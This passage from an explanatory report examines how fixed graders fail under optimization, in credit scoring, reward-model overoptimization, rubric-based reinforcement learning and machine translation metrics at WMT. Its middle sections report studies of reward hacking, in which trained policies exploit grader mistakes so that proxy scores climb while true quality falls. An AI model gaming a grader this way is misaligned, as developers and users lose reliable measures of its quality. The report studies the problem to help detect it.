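| Middle | 40% | 35% | 0.007 |
| High | 40% | 25% | 0.071 |

The total is about 0.22, and rules of thumb differ on how large a change that is. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data quality measures for medical AI, treats anything above 0.2 as significant, while *A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* (2022) cites a rule that classifies values between 0.1 and 0.25 as a small change.

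A formal statistical test with known error rates could replace these cutoffs, and *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) develops one. But du Pisanie and colleagues warn that statistical significance is of doubtful use with the very large samples banks often have. Medicare's test for topped-out measures had a similar weakness. The index can also react too strongly to a nearly empty band. If a band's share drops from 5% to 0.01%, that band alone adds 0.31 to the index.

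The more serious limitation is that the formula does not include defaults. Suppose the score predicts default rates of 10%, 5% and 2% for the low, middle and high bands. In the first case below, the mix of customers changes as in the table above, but the risk in each band stays the same. In the second, actual default rates rise to 20%, 8% and 2% with no change in the mix.

| What changed | Stability index | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
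|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of customers | 0.22 | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| Link between score and default | 0 | 4.8% | 8.0% |

The index raises an alarm when the score is still accurate and misses the case in which the score has failed. The subprime model's failure was largely one the index would miss. The mix of borrowers also changed, but the average credit score in the sample rose from 603 in 2000 to 639 in 2005, which looked like an improvement. The index would register such a shift if it were large enough, but it would not show whether the shift was good or bad.

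The index can also change because of the way a bank measures its customers. Du Pisanie and colleagues imagine a score that treats several recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk. If a new lender checks everyone's credit record for a marketing campaign, all customers gain an enquiry and look riskier, though their risk hasn't changed.

Banks also need to check individual characteristics, because changes in two of them can cancel out in the overall score. In the 2022 simulation, the index for the overall risk bands was only 0.093 even though the number of credit enquiries changed greatly.

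Comparing predictions with outcomes would eventually expose the failure in the second row of the table, especially if the bank does so for each band, but it wouldn't expose a self-fulfilling score. Suppose a bank predicts that 12% of a group will default, charges them a high interest rate, and 12% do default. The score passes the check even if only 8% would have defaulted at a lower interest rate. To find that out, the bank would need evidence from similar customers who were charged less interest.

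### What bank supervisors expect

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other American banking agencies revised their advice on these checks. Their *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced guidance from 2011. The agencies also withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit scoring models, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

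The new guidance describes two kinds of check that roughly match those above. Outcomes analysis compares a model's output with what happened, for example by back-testing it on past cases. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs as expected as products, clients or market conditions change. If performance falls outside the bank's own limits, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. The guidance also recommends review by experts independent enough to challenge the model and influential enough to get it changed. Banks that buy a model should monitor it too, even if the supplier keeps the formula secret.

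The guidance prescribes no particular test, and supervisors won't criticize a bank merely for not following it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. They expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Its list of changes to monitor doesn't specifically mention people adapting to the model, which was the central problem in the subprime case. Rajan and colleagues had recommended estimating default risk more cautiously after such a change, until there is enough new data to refit the model.

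The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because the agencies consider them too new and fast-changing. A bank that used a language model to grade loan applications by rubric would have to decide for itself how to check the model.

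## What happens to a fixed grader while a system is trained against it?

The subprime default model failed because lenders began approving borrowers unlike those in its data. Training can similarly move a policy's outputs away from a grader's data, but faster, sometimes within a few hundred steps. Each step also shifts the outputs toward those the grader scores highly, including those it overrates.

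### Why search favors overrated answers

The simplest way to optimize against a grader is best-of-n selection, which leaves the policy itself unchanged. The policy writes n answers to a prompt, the grader scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a rubric grader's score as

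score = true quality + bias + noise

An answer can get the highest score because it is good or because the grader overrates it. Suppose the true quality of a policy's answers to a prompt and the grader's error both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the error averages zero and is unrelated to quality. The highest-scoring of 16 answers will then score about 2.5 points above the average answer but be only about 1.25 points better. The highest-scoring of 1,000 will score about 4.6 points above average and be about 2.3 points better. The grader is right on average about a randomly chosen answer, but it overrates the highest-scoring one, and by more as the number of answers grows.

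Because of the same effect, a hospital that scored 25 points above average was actually only about 16 points better than average. The effect inflates scores, but it can't explain a fall in quality, because in this example a wider search still finds better answers on average. Quality falls only if the grader's errors get worse as the answers change.

Reinforcement learning can cause this. Suppose the starting policy sometimes ends an answer with a short summary, and raters tend to prefer those answers because they are better organized. The reward model learns to score answers with summaries higher. Training then makes these answers more probable, so the next batch contains more of them, including some with long or repeated summaries. These also score well, because the raters never saw such answers and so never rejected any. Each update starts from the policy the last one produced, so the answers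 can keep changing in the same direction long after they have left the range the raters saw. Wolf and colleagues note that earlier research found reward models poorly calibrated for high-scoring answers, which training produces more and more of.

### The overoptimization curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how far a developer can optimize against a reward model before quality falls. In place of human raters, they used a gold model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). They generated pairs of answers and labeled the one with the higher gold model score as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on as many as 90,000 of these comparisons. They optimized a policy against each proxy and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

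The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and the starting policy's average gold score is zero, these curves fit the results:

best-of-n selection: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

A larger α means faster improvement, and a larger β means overoptimization reduces the gains sooner. Both values depend on the proxy and the optimization method. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.1, the gold score under best-of-n selection peaks at 2.5 when d is 5 and is back to its starting value when d reaches 10.

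For best-of-n selection, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so the formula also shows how many answers each distance requires.

| Answers per prompt (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 1.17 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.84 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 2.16 |
| About 200 billion | 25 | 5 | 2.50 |
| About 7 × 10⁴³ | 100 | 10 | 0 |

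With these values, no one could generate enough answers to reach the peak. A less accurate proxy has a larger β. If β is 0.2, the gold score peaks at only 1.25, and a developer reaches that peak with about 1,400 answers per prompt.

The curve for reinforcement learning falls more gently after its peak. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold score peaks at about 1.36 when d is 2.7 and returns to zero when d is 7.4. The formula can't be right for very small distances, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

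Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then used it to predict results for up to 60,000. The prediction held, which is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they had already seen. The results cover distances only up to about 3.2, so the last two rows of the table are extrapolation.

They also found that KL divergence is a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-n selection for the same improvement, since a policy can change in many ways that affect neither score. A KL limit that is safe for one method may therefore be too strict or too loose for another. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning did not measurably improve the gold score at a given KL distance. It made training settle earlier, much like stopping the run early, though they warn that this result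 may depend on their training settings.

The larger policy did not overoptimize more than the smaller one. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, although the larger one started with a higher score and gained less.

### How far does more data help?

In the 2022 experiment, proxies fitted to more comparisons gave better gold scores, but no clear formula for the effect emerged. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) supply one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold score achievable with each proxy grew roughly as √(ln M).

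This growth is so slow that, by the formula, going from 600 comparisons to about 10,000 yields as much improvement as going from 10,000 to 300,000. The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They barely distinguish √(ln M) from ln M for the smallest proxy, where the two formulas explain 99.2% and 99.0% of the variation.

The paper also derives an upper limit on the improvement, assuming that the quality of possible answers follows a bell curve:

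gain ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 0.001 and M is 300,000, the second term is about 6.4. Allowing more than 6.4 nats of divergence then can't raise the limit above about 3.6 standard deviations. Ten times as much data would raise it only to about 4.2. The practical advice is to increase the allowed KL divergence in step with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because allowing less gives up improvement and allowing more risks overoptimization.

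Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n selection and a reweighting of existing answers that approximates reinforcement learning. They left training a policy and testing with human preferences to future work.

### The same pattern with rubric graders

Training can exploit a grader's mistakes even when the grader is a language model applying a written rubric, whose specific criteria might seem harder to exploit than a reward model. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a policy with 8 billion parameters on medical questions, using GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, they tested the policy on a separate set of medical questions and scored its answers with both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The stronger model cost 20 times as much, which made it too expensive to grade every training answer.

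Both scores rose at first. The gold score, from the stronger judge, peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score, from GPT-4o-mini, kept climbing to 72%. In a similar experiment with science questions, the gold score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. If the stronger judge were just harsher by a constant amount, the gold score would be lower throughout but would still rise whenever the proxy score did. The fact that the scores moved in opposite directions is therefore better evidence of overoptimization than the size of the gap between them.

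Yang and colleagues then tried leaving out a random 30% or 50% of the rubric's criteria at each step, so that no single criterion earned a reward every time. This usually reduced the later decline. In the science experiment, for instance, leaving out half the criteria meant the gold score fell by 16.4 points instead of 21.5. But the peaks were about as high either way, so a developer who could recognize the peak and stop there would do about as well without dropping criteria.

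Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that reward hacking depends heavily on the grader's accuracy. They trained one policy with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and another with a more accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models then checked, at 25-step intervals, the criteria that the grader had just begun to mark as satisfied. With GPT-4o-mini, the share of these criteria that all three judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% across the two subjects, with no upward trend.

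These rates cover only new passes, so 65% doesn't mean that most of GPT-4o-mini's passes were wrong. Before training, it had wrongly passed only about 10% of the medical criteria, but that rate was a poor predictor of how often the gains from training would be false.

The two graders made similar kinds of mistakes, though GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. In 36% of cases, the grader accepted an answer that satisfied only some parts of a criterion. In another 35%, it gave credit for something the answer implied or left out. In the remaining 29%, it accepted something related to the requirement but different from it. These proportions barely changed during training, which suggests that the policy produced more answers that triggered the same kinds of errors, rather than finding new kinds to trigger. *MetaRubric* (2026) also found that graders gave credit for missing content throughout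 training, while a panel's scores declined.

A more accurate grader can't fix a rubric that omits something important. Judges preferred the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the original model when they used the rubric, but preferred the original when they compared the answers without it. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but they were less accurate, less concise and less relevant. A gold judge that uses the same rubric as the grader would miss these losses. Schools made a similar trade when they moved lessons from statistics to algebra.

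A single gold score can also hide a fault that grows while overall performance improves. *CriticHack* (2026) reports this in robot training, where a simulator independently of the grader recorded what the robot did. The robot completed its task more often, but a specific failure that the grader didn't penalize properly became more common.

### Can a gold model stand in for people?

A gold model is useful because it can score thousands of answers consistently, but researchers have to show that people would judge those answers similarly. Mahmoud and colleagues compared each of their three judges with human graders. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement, the judges scored 79 to 81, about as high as human graders score against one another in comparable tests. This supports using the panel to compare policies, though individual verdicts can still be wrong.

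A simulated rater can agree well with people and still fail to reproduce overoptimization. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a system for simulating human feedback, compared two kinds of simulated rater. A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with people better than a mixture of simulated raters did, but its judgments were consistent, while the mixture's varied more, as people's do. Policies overoptimized when trained on feedback from people or from the mixture, but not when trained on feedback from the single prompt. A developer who relied on the single prompt would have concluded that training could safely continue much longer.

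*AlpacaFarm* suggests that inconsistent ratings produce a less accurate reward model. Inconsistency can't be the only cause of overoptimization, because the labels in the 2022 experiment were perfectly consistent and the gold score still fell. But a consistent gold model may make human feedback look easier to optimize against than it is.

The gold and proxy models may also share mistakes. In the 2022 experiment, all the reward models had the same basic design as GPT-3. If both models overrate confident answers, training will raise both scores, and the gold curve will understate the problem. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and also point out that human raters sometimes choose answers that only appear to meet their needs, so even a perfect imitation of the raters could be wrong about quality.

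The evidence for a rise followed by a fall is strong, because researchers have found this pattern with different graders, subjects and gold standards. The location of the peak is much less certain, and a developer can't use α and β from a simulated experiment to decide when to stop training on human preferences. Gao and colleagues also warn that their curves may not hold for policies that can deliberately manipulate a grader, which theirs could not.

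### When every answer passes

Training can also leave a grader with little ability to tell answers apart. In Yang and colleagues' medical experiment, the average score on the training rubrics reached 98% in the last third of the run, which left very little room for scores to differ between training answers. The gold score on the separate test was only about 28%, but the two figures come from different questions, so the gap between them doesn't measure score inflation.

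This matters especially for a common training method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which both Yang and Mahmoud used. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm gives each answer an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. If six of eight answers pass with a reward of 1 and two fail with a reward of 0, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each pass has an advantage of 0.58 and each failure has an advantage of −1.73. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the rewards do not change the policy.

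Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call these silent groups. If each of G answers independently passes with probability p, the chance of a silent group is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

| Chance that an answer passes | Groups of 8 | Groups of 16 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |
| 80% | 17% | 3% | Under 0.01% |
| 90% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
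| 95% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 99% | 92% | 85% | 53% |

With groups of eight, a rubric item that half of all answers pass almost always gives a signal. Once 95% pass, about 66% of groups give no signal. That share is even higher if the pass rate varies between prompts but still averages 95%. In the extreme case, every answer to 95% of the prompts passes and every answer to the rest fails, so no group gives a signal.

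Bay and Yearick applied the formula to 215,608 mathematics problems, using one language model's success rate on each. With groups of eight, 44% of groups would be silent. With groups of 64, the share would fall to 17%, but 11% of the problems would give no signal at any group size, because the model had solved them in all 64 attempts or in none. In a small simulated training run, the share of silent groups rose toward 100% as the policy mastered its problems.

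The calculation applies to the whole reward only if the rubric has one item. With ten independent items, each with a 95% pass rate, fewer than 2% of groups of eight answers would have identical results on every item. Training would continue, but each item would affect the ranking of answers in only about a third of groups. The items that still varied would have more influence than their weights in the rubric suggest.

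Near saturation, a larger share of the remaining signal also comes from the grader's mistakes. Suppose a grader catches every bad answer but wrongly fails 2% of good ones. If half of all answers are bad, about 2% of the failures it reports are mistakes, but if only 1% of answers are bad, about two-thirds of the reported failures are mistakes. Dividing by the standard deviation makes this worse. If the grader wrongly fails one of eight equally good answers, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it were bad.

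When all eight answers in a group get the same score, the scores don't show whether the policy has improved. The answers may all be excellent, or they may all use the same trick to satisfy the grader. If they all use the trick, the group has no higher-scoring answer without it, so training on the group doesn't steer the policy away from the trick.

### Filtering out silent groups

Trainers often discard groups of answers that all receive the same score and generate new groups until the batch is full. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and its academic partners, introduced this method and called it dynamic sampling. The policy wrote 16 answers to each mathematics problem, and the system kept a problem only if some answers were right and some wrong. Adding the filter to four earlier changes raised the score on AIME 2024, a set of difficult competition problems, from 42 to 50. Because *DAPO* added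 the changes one after another, the eight-point gain is the filter's effect on top of the other four, which may differ from its effect alone.

The filter requires more computation as the policy improves. If 66% of groups are silent, the policy has to generate about three groups for each one it keeps, and if 92% are silent, it has to generate about 13. *DAPO* argues that this needn't slow training, because in many systems the longest answers take up most of the generation time, and its run reached the same performance faster with the filter. But *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that, with groups of eight, dynamic sampling increased computation without improving accuracy.

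*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that the filter biases training toward problems of middling difficulty. If the policy solves a problem 5% of the time, all eight answers will be wrong in about two-thirds of groups, so the filter usually discards the problem even though the policy has much to learn from it. Reinforce-Ada generates more answers for such problems instead of the same number for every problem.

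A larger share of mixed groups also doesn't guarantee better results. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) tested a filter that predicts how often the policy will solve each problem and keeps those with a suitable success rate. It increased the share of mixed groups by 8 to 19 percentage points in every setting. Accuracy improved significantly in four of the five settings where the average predicted success rate was below 50% and the filter replaced problems that were too hard. There was no significant improvement in the other seven settings, which were saturated because most problems were already easy.

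Filtering keeps the training batch informative, but it doesn't restore the grader's ability to distinguish between the discarded answers. It can also hide saturation from a developer who tracks the average reward in the filtered batches, because the groups in which every answer passed have been removed. Recording how many groups the filter rejects, and whether the answers in each group all passed or all failed, would reveal the saturation.

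### Do benchmarks show which reward models train well?

Before paying for a training run, developers want to know how well a reward model will hold up. They usually test it on a benchmark of answers whose ranking is already known. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

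The benchmark predicted the results of best-of-n selection well. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 answers from the same policy, on tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. The correlation between benchmark scores and test results was 0.87. The reward models varied widely in quality, which tends to raise a correlation.

Benchmark scores were much less informative about the results of reinforcement learning. The same researchers trained a policy with each of 17 reward models. The benchmark helped to identify poor reward models, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Some reward models with top scores often failed to improve the policy. This happened when the developers had built the reward model and the policy from different models or trained them on different prompts.

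This comparison used the best version of the policy saved during each training run, so it shows how good a policy each reward model could produce, but not how soon overoptimization began or how severe it became. Two reward models could produce equally good policies at their peaks even if further training against one of them soon made the policy much worse.

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two graders that write out their reasons before choosing between answers. Qwen3-14B scored 87.9% and RRM-32B scored 88.5% on a version of RewardBench 2, and they were within a point of each other on two other benchmarks. When the researchers used each grader to train the same policy, the reward rose steadily in both runs. On separate tests, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

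The researchers traced the difference to the graders' reasons. In one example, a user says that a presentation went terribly. A grader correctly prefers the sympathetic reply to a clinical one, but the reason it gives is that the sympathetic reply has a bulleted list. The verdict is scored as correct on the benchmark, but a policy trained with this grader could learn to write lists instead of showing sympathy. On RewardBench 2, 37% of RRM-32B's correct choices were based on unsound reasons, compared with 20% of Qwen3-14B's.

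The explanation is plausible, but two graders are too few to establish it, and they may have differed in other ways. Lai and colleagues also used a single model, Gemini 3 Pro, both to write the reference reasons and to judge whether each grader's reasons matched them. A grader that reasons soundly but differently from Gemini could therefore look worse than it is. Their results do show that this version of the benchmark is close to saturation. Almost all the graders they tested scored between 83% and 93%, so accuracy is little help in choosing between them.

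A benchmark may also be misleading if its test answers differ from those the policy produces. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that a benchmark measures accuracy on a fixed collection of answers, while a reward model in training scores only answers from the current policy. This is less of a problem for best-of-n selection, since choosing among 16 answers moves outputs only a short distance from the starting policy. Malik and colleagues also cite the paper's finding that training depends on how widely a reward model spreads its scores for a policy's answers. A reward model can put every pair in the right order and still train the policy poorly if the scores are almost equal.

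Accuracy is more informative when the reward models are otherwise alike. The 2022 experiment offered weak evidence that proxy reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons do about equally well at choosing the best of 1,000 answers, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on. Those models shared a design, and their test comparisons came from the same source as their training data. A public leaderboard mixes reward models with different origins, so Malik and colleagues recommend that developers use the top model's training recipe to build a reward model suited to the policy they want to train, rather than simply download the top model.

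## What happens when one automated metric both tunes and ranks systems?

Developers of machine translation use learned metrics to choose which of several candidate translations a system gives its user, and to rank the finished system against competitors. If they use the same metric for both, a higher score may mean only that the system has been fitted to the metric. Researchers can check for this by comparing metric scores with human judgments of many of the entries in an annual competition, held since 2006 and now called the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT).

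### How a metric chooses a translation

Developers train learned translation metrics much as they train reward models, but usually on people's ratings of individual translations rather than their choices between two answers. COMET and Google's MetricX are two of the best-known families. Some versions compare a translation with a reference translation, usually written by a professional. Others, called quality-estimation metrics, use only the source text and the translation.

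In quality-estimation reranking, the system generates many candidates and outputs the one with the best score, which is the same as best-of-n selection. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding uses a reference-based metric. Because a new text has no reference, MBR decoding uses the candidates as references, scores each candidate against all of them, and picks the one with the best average.

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, give a real example. A customer has phoned to ask whether an order has shipped, and the next sentence, in Chinese, means that the seller says not yet, but it can go out in the afternoon. Three of the English candidates were:

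| Candidate | Meaning | Human penalty | MetricX (lower is better) | CometKiwi (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Not yet, will ship in the afternoon | 1 | 0.659 | 0.83 |
| B | Not in stock yet, can ship this afternoon | 11 | 0.259 | 0.70 |
| C | Not ready yet, would ship that afternoon | 0 | 0.264 | 0.87 |

Reranking with CometKiwi, a quality-estimation metric from the COMET family, picked C. MBR decoding with MetricX picked B, which mentions stock although the source doesn't. Suppose a metric scores A and B at 80 when it compares them, B and C at 90, and A and C at 70. B then averages 85, C 80 and A 75, so B wins. The calculation doesn't use the Chinese sentence, so a fluent mistake can win if it is similar enough to the other candidates.

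### Better scores, same translations

Kovacs and colleagues had Gemini 1.0 Pro write 128 candidate translations for each source text in 14 language pairs. Choosing among them with MetricX cut the average penalty that MetricX predicts to 0.66, from 1.58 with greedy decoding, which takes the most probable next word each time. Scores on two COMET-family metrics also improved, from 82.3 to 85.5 on XCOMET-XXL and from 76.8 to 79.0 on CometKiwi. But the score on chrF, an older formula that counts the short character strings a translation shares with the reference, fell from 57.2 to 50.3.

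Human annotators then marked the errors in translations of 400 source texts in each of six language pairs. Choosing translations with a single metric did not generally beat greedy decoding. In four cases, including MetricX for Chinese to English, it was significantly worse, even though other learned metrics rated those translations significantly better. In widely spoken languages the chosen translations tended to be more fluent, but in most pairs they contained more errors of meaning.

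Earlier studies found that people preferred translations chosen this way. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that those gains came mostly from fluency and style, and that newer systems are already fluent without selection. If they are right, the metrics became less useful for choosing translations because the systems had improved in the qualities the metrics measured best.

Combining metrics worked better. One method ranked the 128 candidates by each of several metrics and chose the candidate with the best average rank. People rated its translations significantly better overall than those from greedy decoding, probably because a mistake that one metric overlooks may lower a candidate's rank on another. The study used one translation model and one rater per translation, so the size of the benefit could differ in other settings.

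### Metric interference

*Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "metric interference" for the general problem of using the same metric, or related metrics, to both shape and evaluate a system's output. The researchers had a translation model write 20 Chinese translations of each English text, then used different metrics to choose among them. BLEURT, like COMET, is a learned metric.

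| Method of choosing | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 43.23 |
| MBR with COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 39.75 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 38.91 |
| MBR with chrF | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 | 43.45 |

Translations chosen using COMET, BLEURT or chrF scored highest on the metric used to choose them. A gain of more than one COMET point would ordinarily suggest that people prefer the new system more than 90% of the time, but Pombal and colleagues warn that this is probably an overestimate when COMET was used to choose the translations. COMET scores improved while chrF scores worsened for about a third of the translations, and the two metrics moved in the same direction for most of the rest.

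Interference was milder when a metric was used only to help select training data. The researchers trained a small model several times, each time on 80,000 examples chosen from 10 million with a different metric. Most metrics gave these models better scores than a model trained on randomly chosen examples, so the improvement was probably real. But each metric also gave its best score to the model trained on its own selection, so the scores couldn't show which selection was best.

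The MintAdjust correction estimates what a system's COMET score would have been without interference. It learns how COMET scores relate to other metrics' scores on translations that COMET did not help choose. For a system that did use COMET, it replaces the actual COMET score with one predicted from the other metrics' scores.

The researchers tested MintAdjust on the 2024 WMT competition, where a system called Tower-v2 had used COMET to choose its translations. They measured how closely each metric matched human raters when comparing Tower-v2 with its rivals, on a scale where 1 means the same order with the same statistical confidence. Across all rivals, MintAdjust and uncorrected COMET both scored 0.828. For comparisons with the strongest rivals, MintAdjust scored 0.685 and COMET 0.678. One variant reached 0.866 across all rivals, but it was the best of 18 tried on the same data, so selection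 probably inflated that figure.

### The 2025 competition

In August 2025, the WMT organizers published an automatic ranking of that year's entries before the human results were ready. It combined three learned metrics with two language models that graded translations using a prompt called GEMBA. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that the ranking might favor systems that had used MBR decoding or quality estimation. They added that some teams had also trained on GEMBA scores.

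*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports the human ratings, which covered 16 language pairs. In 14 of these, the automatic ranking had used the learned metrics and language-model graders. Shy-hunyuan-MT, built on a Tencent model with 7 billion parameters, ranked first automatically in all 14, but human raters placed it in the top group in only three: English to Italian, English to Korean and Czech to Ukrainian. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with human raters than in the automatic ranking, finishing in the top group in 14 of the 16 pairs. The table shows five of the pairs in which Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first automatically.

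| Translation from English into | Human rank of Shy-hunyuan-MT | Its human score | Human score of Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 1–4 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| Czech | 2 | 87.1 | 88.7 |
| Icelandic | 5 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| Japanese | 8–12 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 11–16 | 3.2 | 60.6 |

*Scores run from 0 to 100. A range means that the entry was statistically indistinguishable from its neighbors. Human translations compete in the ranking too.*

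The organizers say the discrepancy "may be due to" the entry's training, which used scores from XCOMET-XXL and from GEMBA with the language model DeepSeek V3. The automatic ranking used XCOMET-XL, a smaller version of XCOMET-XXL, and GEMBA with two other language models. Training on one set of metrics thus seems to have raised the entry's scores on similar ones. The entry still performed well, winning in 10 language pairs among the smaller, openly available systems.

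For Japanese, In2x, which used MBR decoding, fell from second in the automatic ranking to a tie somewhere between ninth and sixteenth in the human ranking. Mistral-Medium, a general-purpose model, rose from tenth to about third among the machine systems. An entry could use metrics to choose translations and still do well with human raters. Algharb, which used both MBR decoding and quality estimation, rose from fourth to first for Chinese.

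The competition also included a general model, Command A, and a version of it tuned for translation that used MBR decoding. People rated both in seven of the 14 language pairs, and the automatic ranking put the tuned version ahead in all seven. The human raters found the tuned version clearly better in three, about equal in two and clearly worse in two. In Egyptian Arabic, they gave it 34.6 and the general model 74.0. The tuning therefore brought real improvement in some pairs, but the automatic ranking did not distinguish them from the pairs where it hadn't.

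For Egyptian Arabic, many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of the dialect. Kocmi and colleagues think quality-estimation metrics would probably miss this because they typically aren't told which language to expect. An entry could therefore have lost points with human raters even without tuning. The drops in Icelandic and Japanese are better evidence of interference, although none of these comparisons varied only the tuning.

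### Why a second metric may not help

The usual way to detect interference is to score a system before and after tuning, using the tuning metric, an unrelated metric and human raters. The unrelated metric serves as an audit measure, as the federal survey did for state school tests. If only the tuning metric's score rises, the gain is probably score inflation.

An unrelated metric is hard to find, because many learned metrics are trained on the same WMT ratings or built on the same language model. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) lists COMET22, CometKiwi22 and BERTScore as metrics that use the language model XLM-RoBERTa-large. If that model represents two different meanings almost identically, all three metrics may miss the same mistranslation.

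In the earlier example of choosing among 16 answers, the chosen answer scored 2.5 points above average on the grader but was only 1.25 points better than average. Suppose a second grader has errors of the same size, and half of their variance comes from mistakes it shares with the first. Its expected score for the chosen answer would be about 1.9 points above average. That score would seem to support most of the 2.5-point gain and would reveal only half of the inflation. If the two graders shared all their errors, the second would also score the answer 2.5 points above average.

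Real metrics behave in a similar way. In the 2024 experiment, people rated translations chosen by MetricX's quality-estimation version as worse than greedy ones, yet six other learned metrics scored them higher. All six belonged to the MetricX or COMET families, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than six independent judgments. Tower-v2 had used COMET to choose its translations, but the 2024 organizers ranked systems with MetricX and CometKiwi. Tower-v2 still came first in the automatic ranking for all 11 language pairs, and human raters did not agree with that ranking. When Pombal and colleagues compared Tower-v2 with its rivals, neither MetricX nor XCOMET matched human raters better than COMET did.

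Cases where two metrics agree with each other but people disagree with both are evidence that the metrics share errors. A high correlation between the metrics doesn't prove this, since two accurate metrics would also agree.

An older formula such as chrF has no training data to share, but it makes other mistakes. It penalizes a good translation that uses different words from the reference, so a drop in chrF can mean that a system has changed its wording without getting worse. In the Tower-v2 comparisons, chrF's agreement with human raters was only 0.60, and 0.46 against the strongest rivals. It did much better in the 2026 competition, for which *Hy-MT3* reports agreement with human rankings of 0.89 for chrF, 0.86 for COMET22, 0.82 for XCOMET-XXL and 0.72 for CometKiwi22. That pattern would fit a loss of validity in the learned metrics, but the systems, texts and references had all changed.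 According to WMT (2026), the references were machine translations that people had edited or that had gone through automatic selection and review, which could affect an overlap-based metric such as chrF.

The best language-model graders reached about 0.92 in 2026, but developers now tune their systems with those graders too. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry in which language models compared candidate translations in pairs and the one with the most wins was used. If this becomes common, agreement between such graders will be weaker evidence about the systems that use them.

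### What a yearly human evaluation adds

A developer working alone sees only that its own system's score has risen. The competition adds systems tuned in other ways, or not tuned on metrics at all, and has people rate all the systems on the same new texts. This exposes interference as a pattern in which the metric ranks tuned systems above rivals that people prefer. Repeating the competition each year also shows whether the problem has spread to newer metrics. The clearest case involved COMET in 2024, and XCOMET and a language-model grader in 2025.

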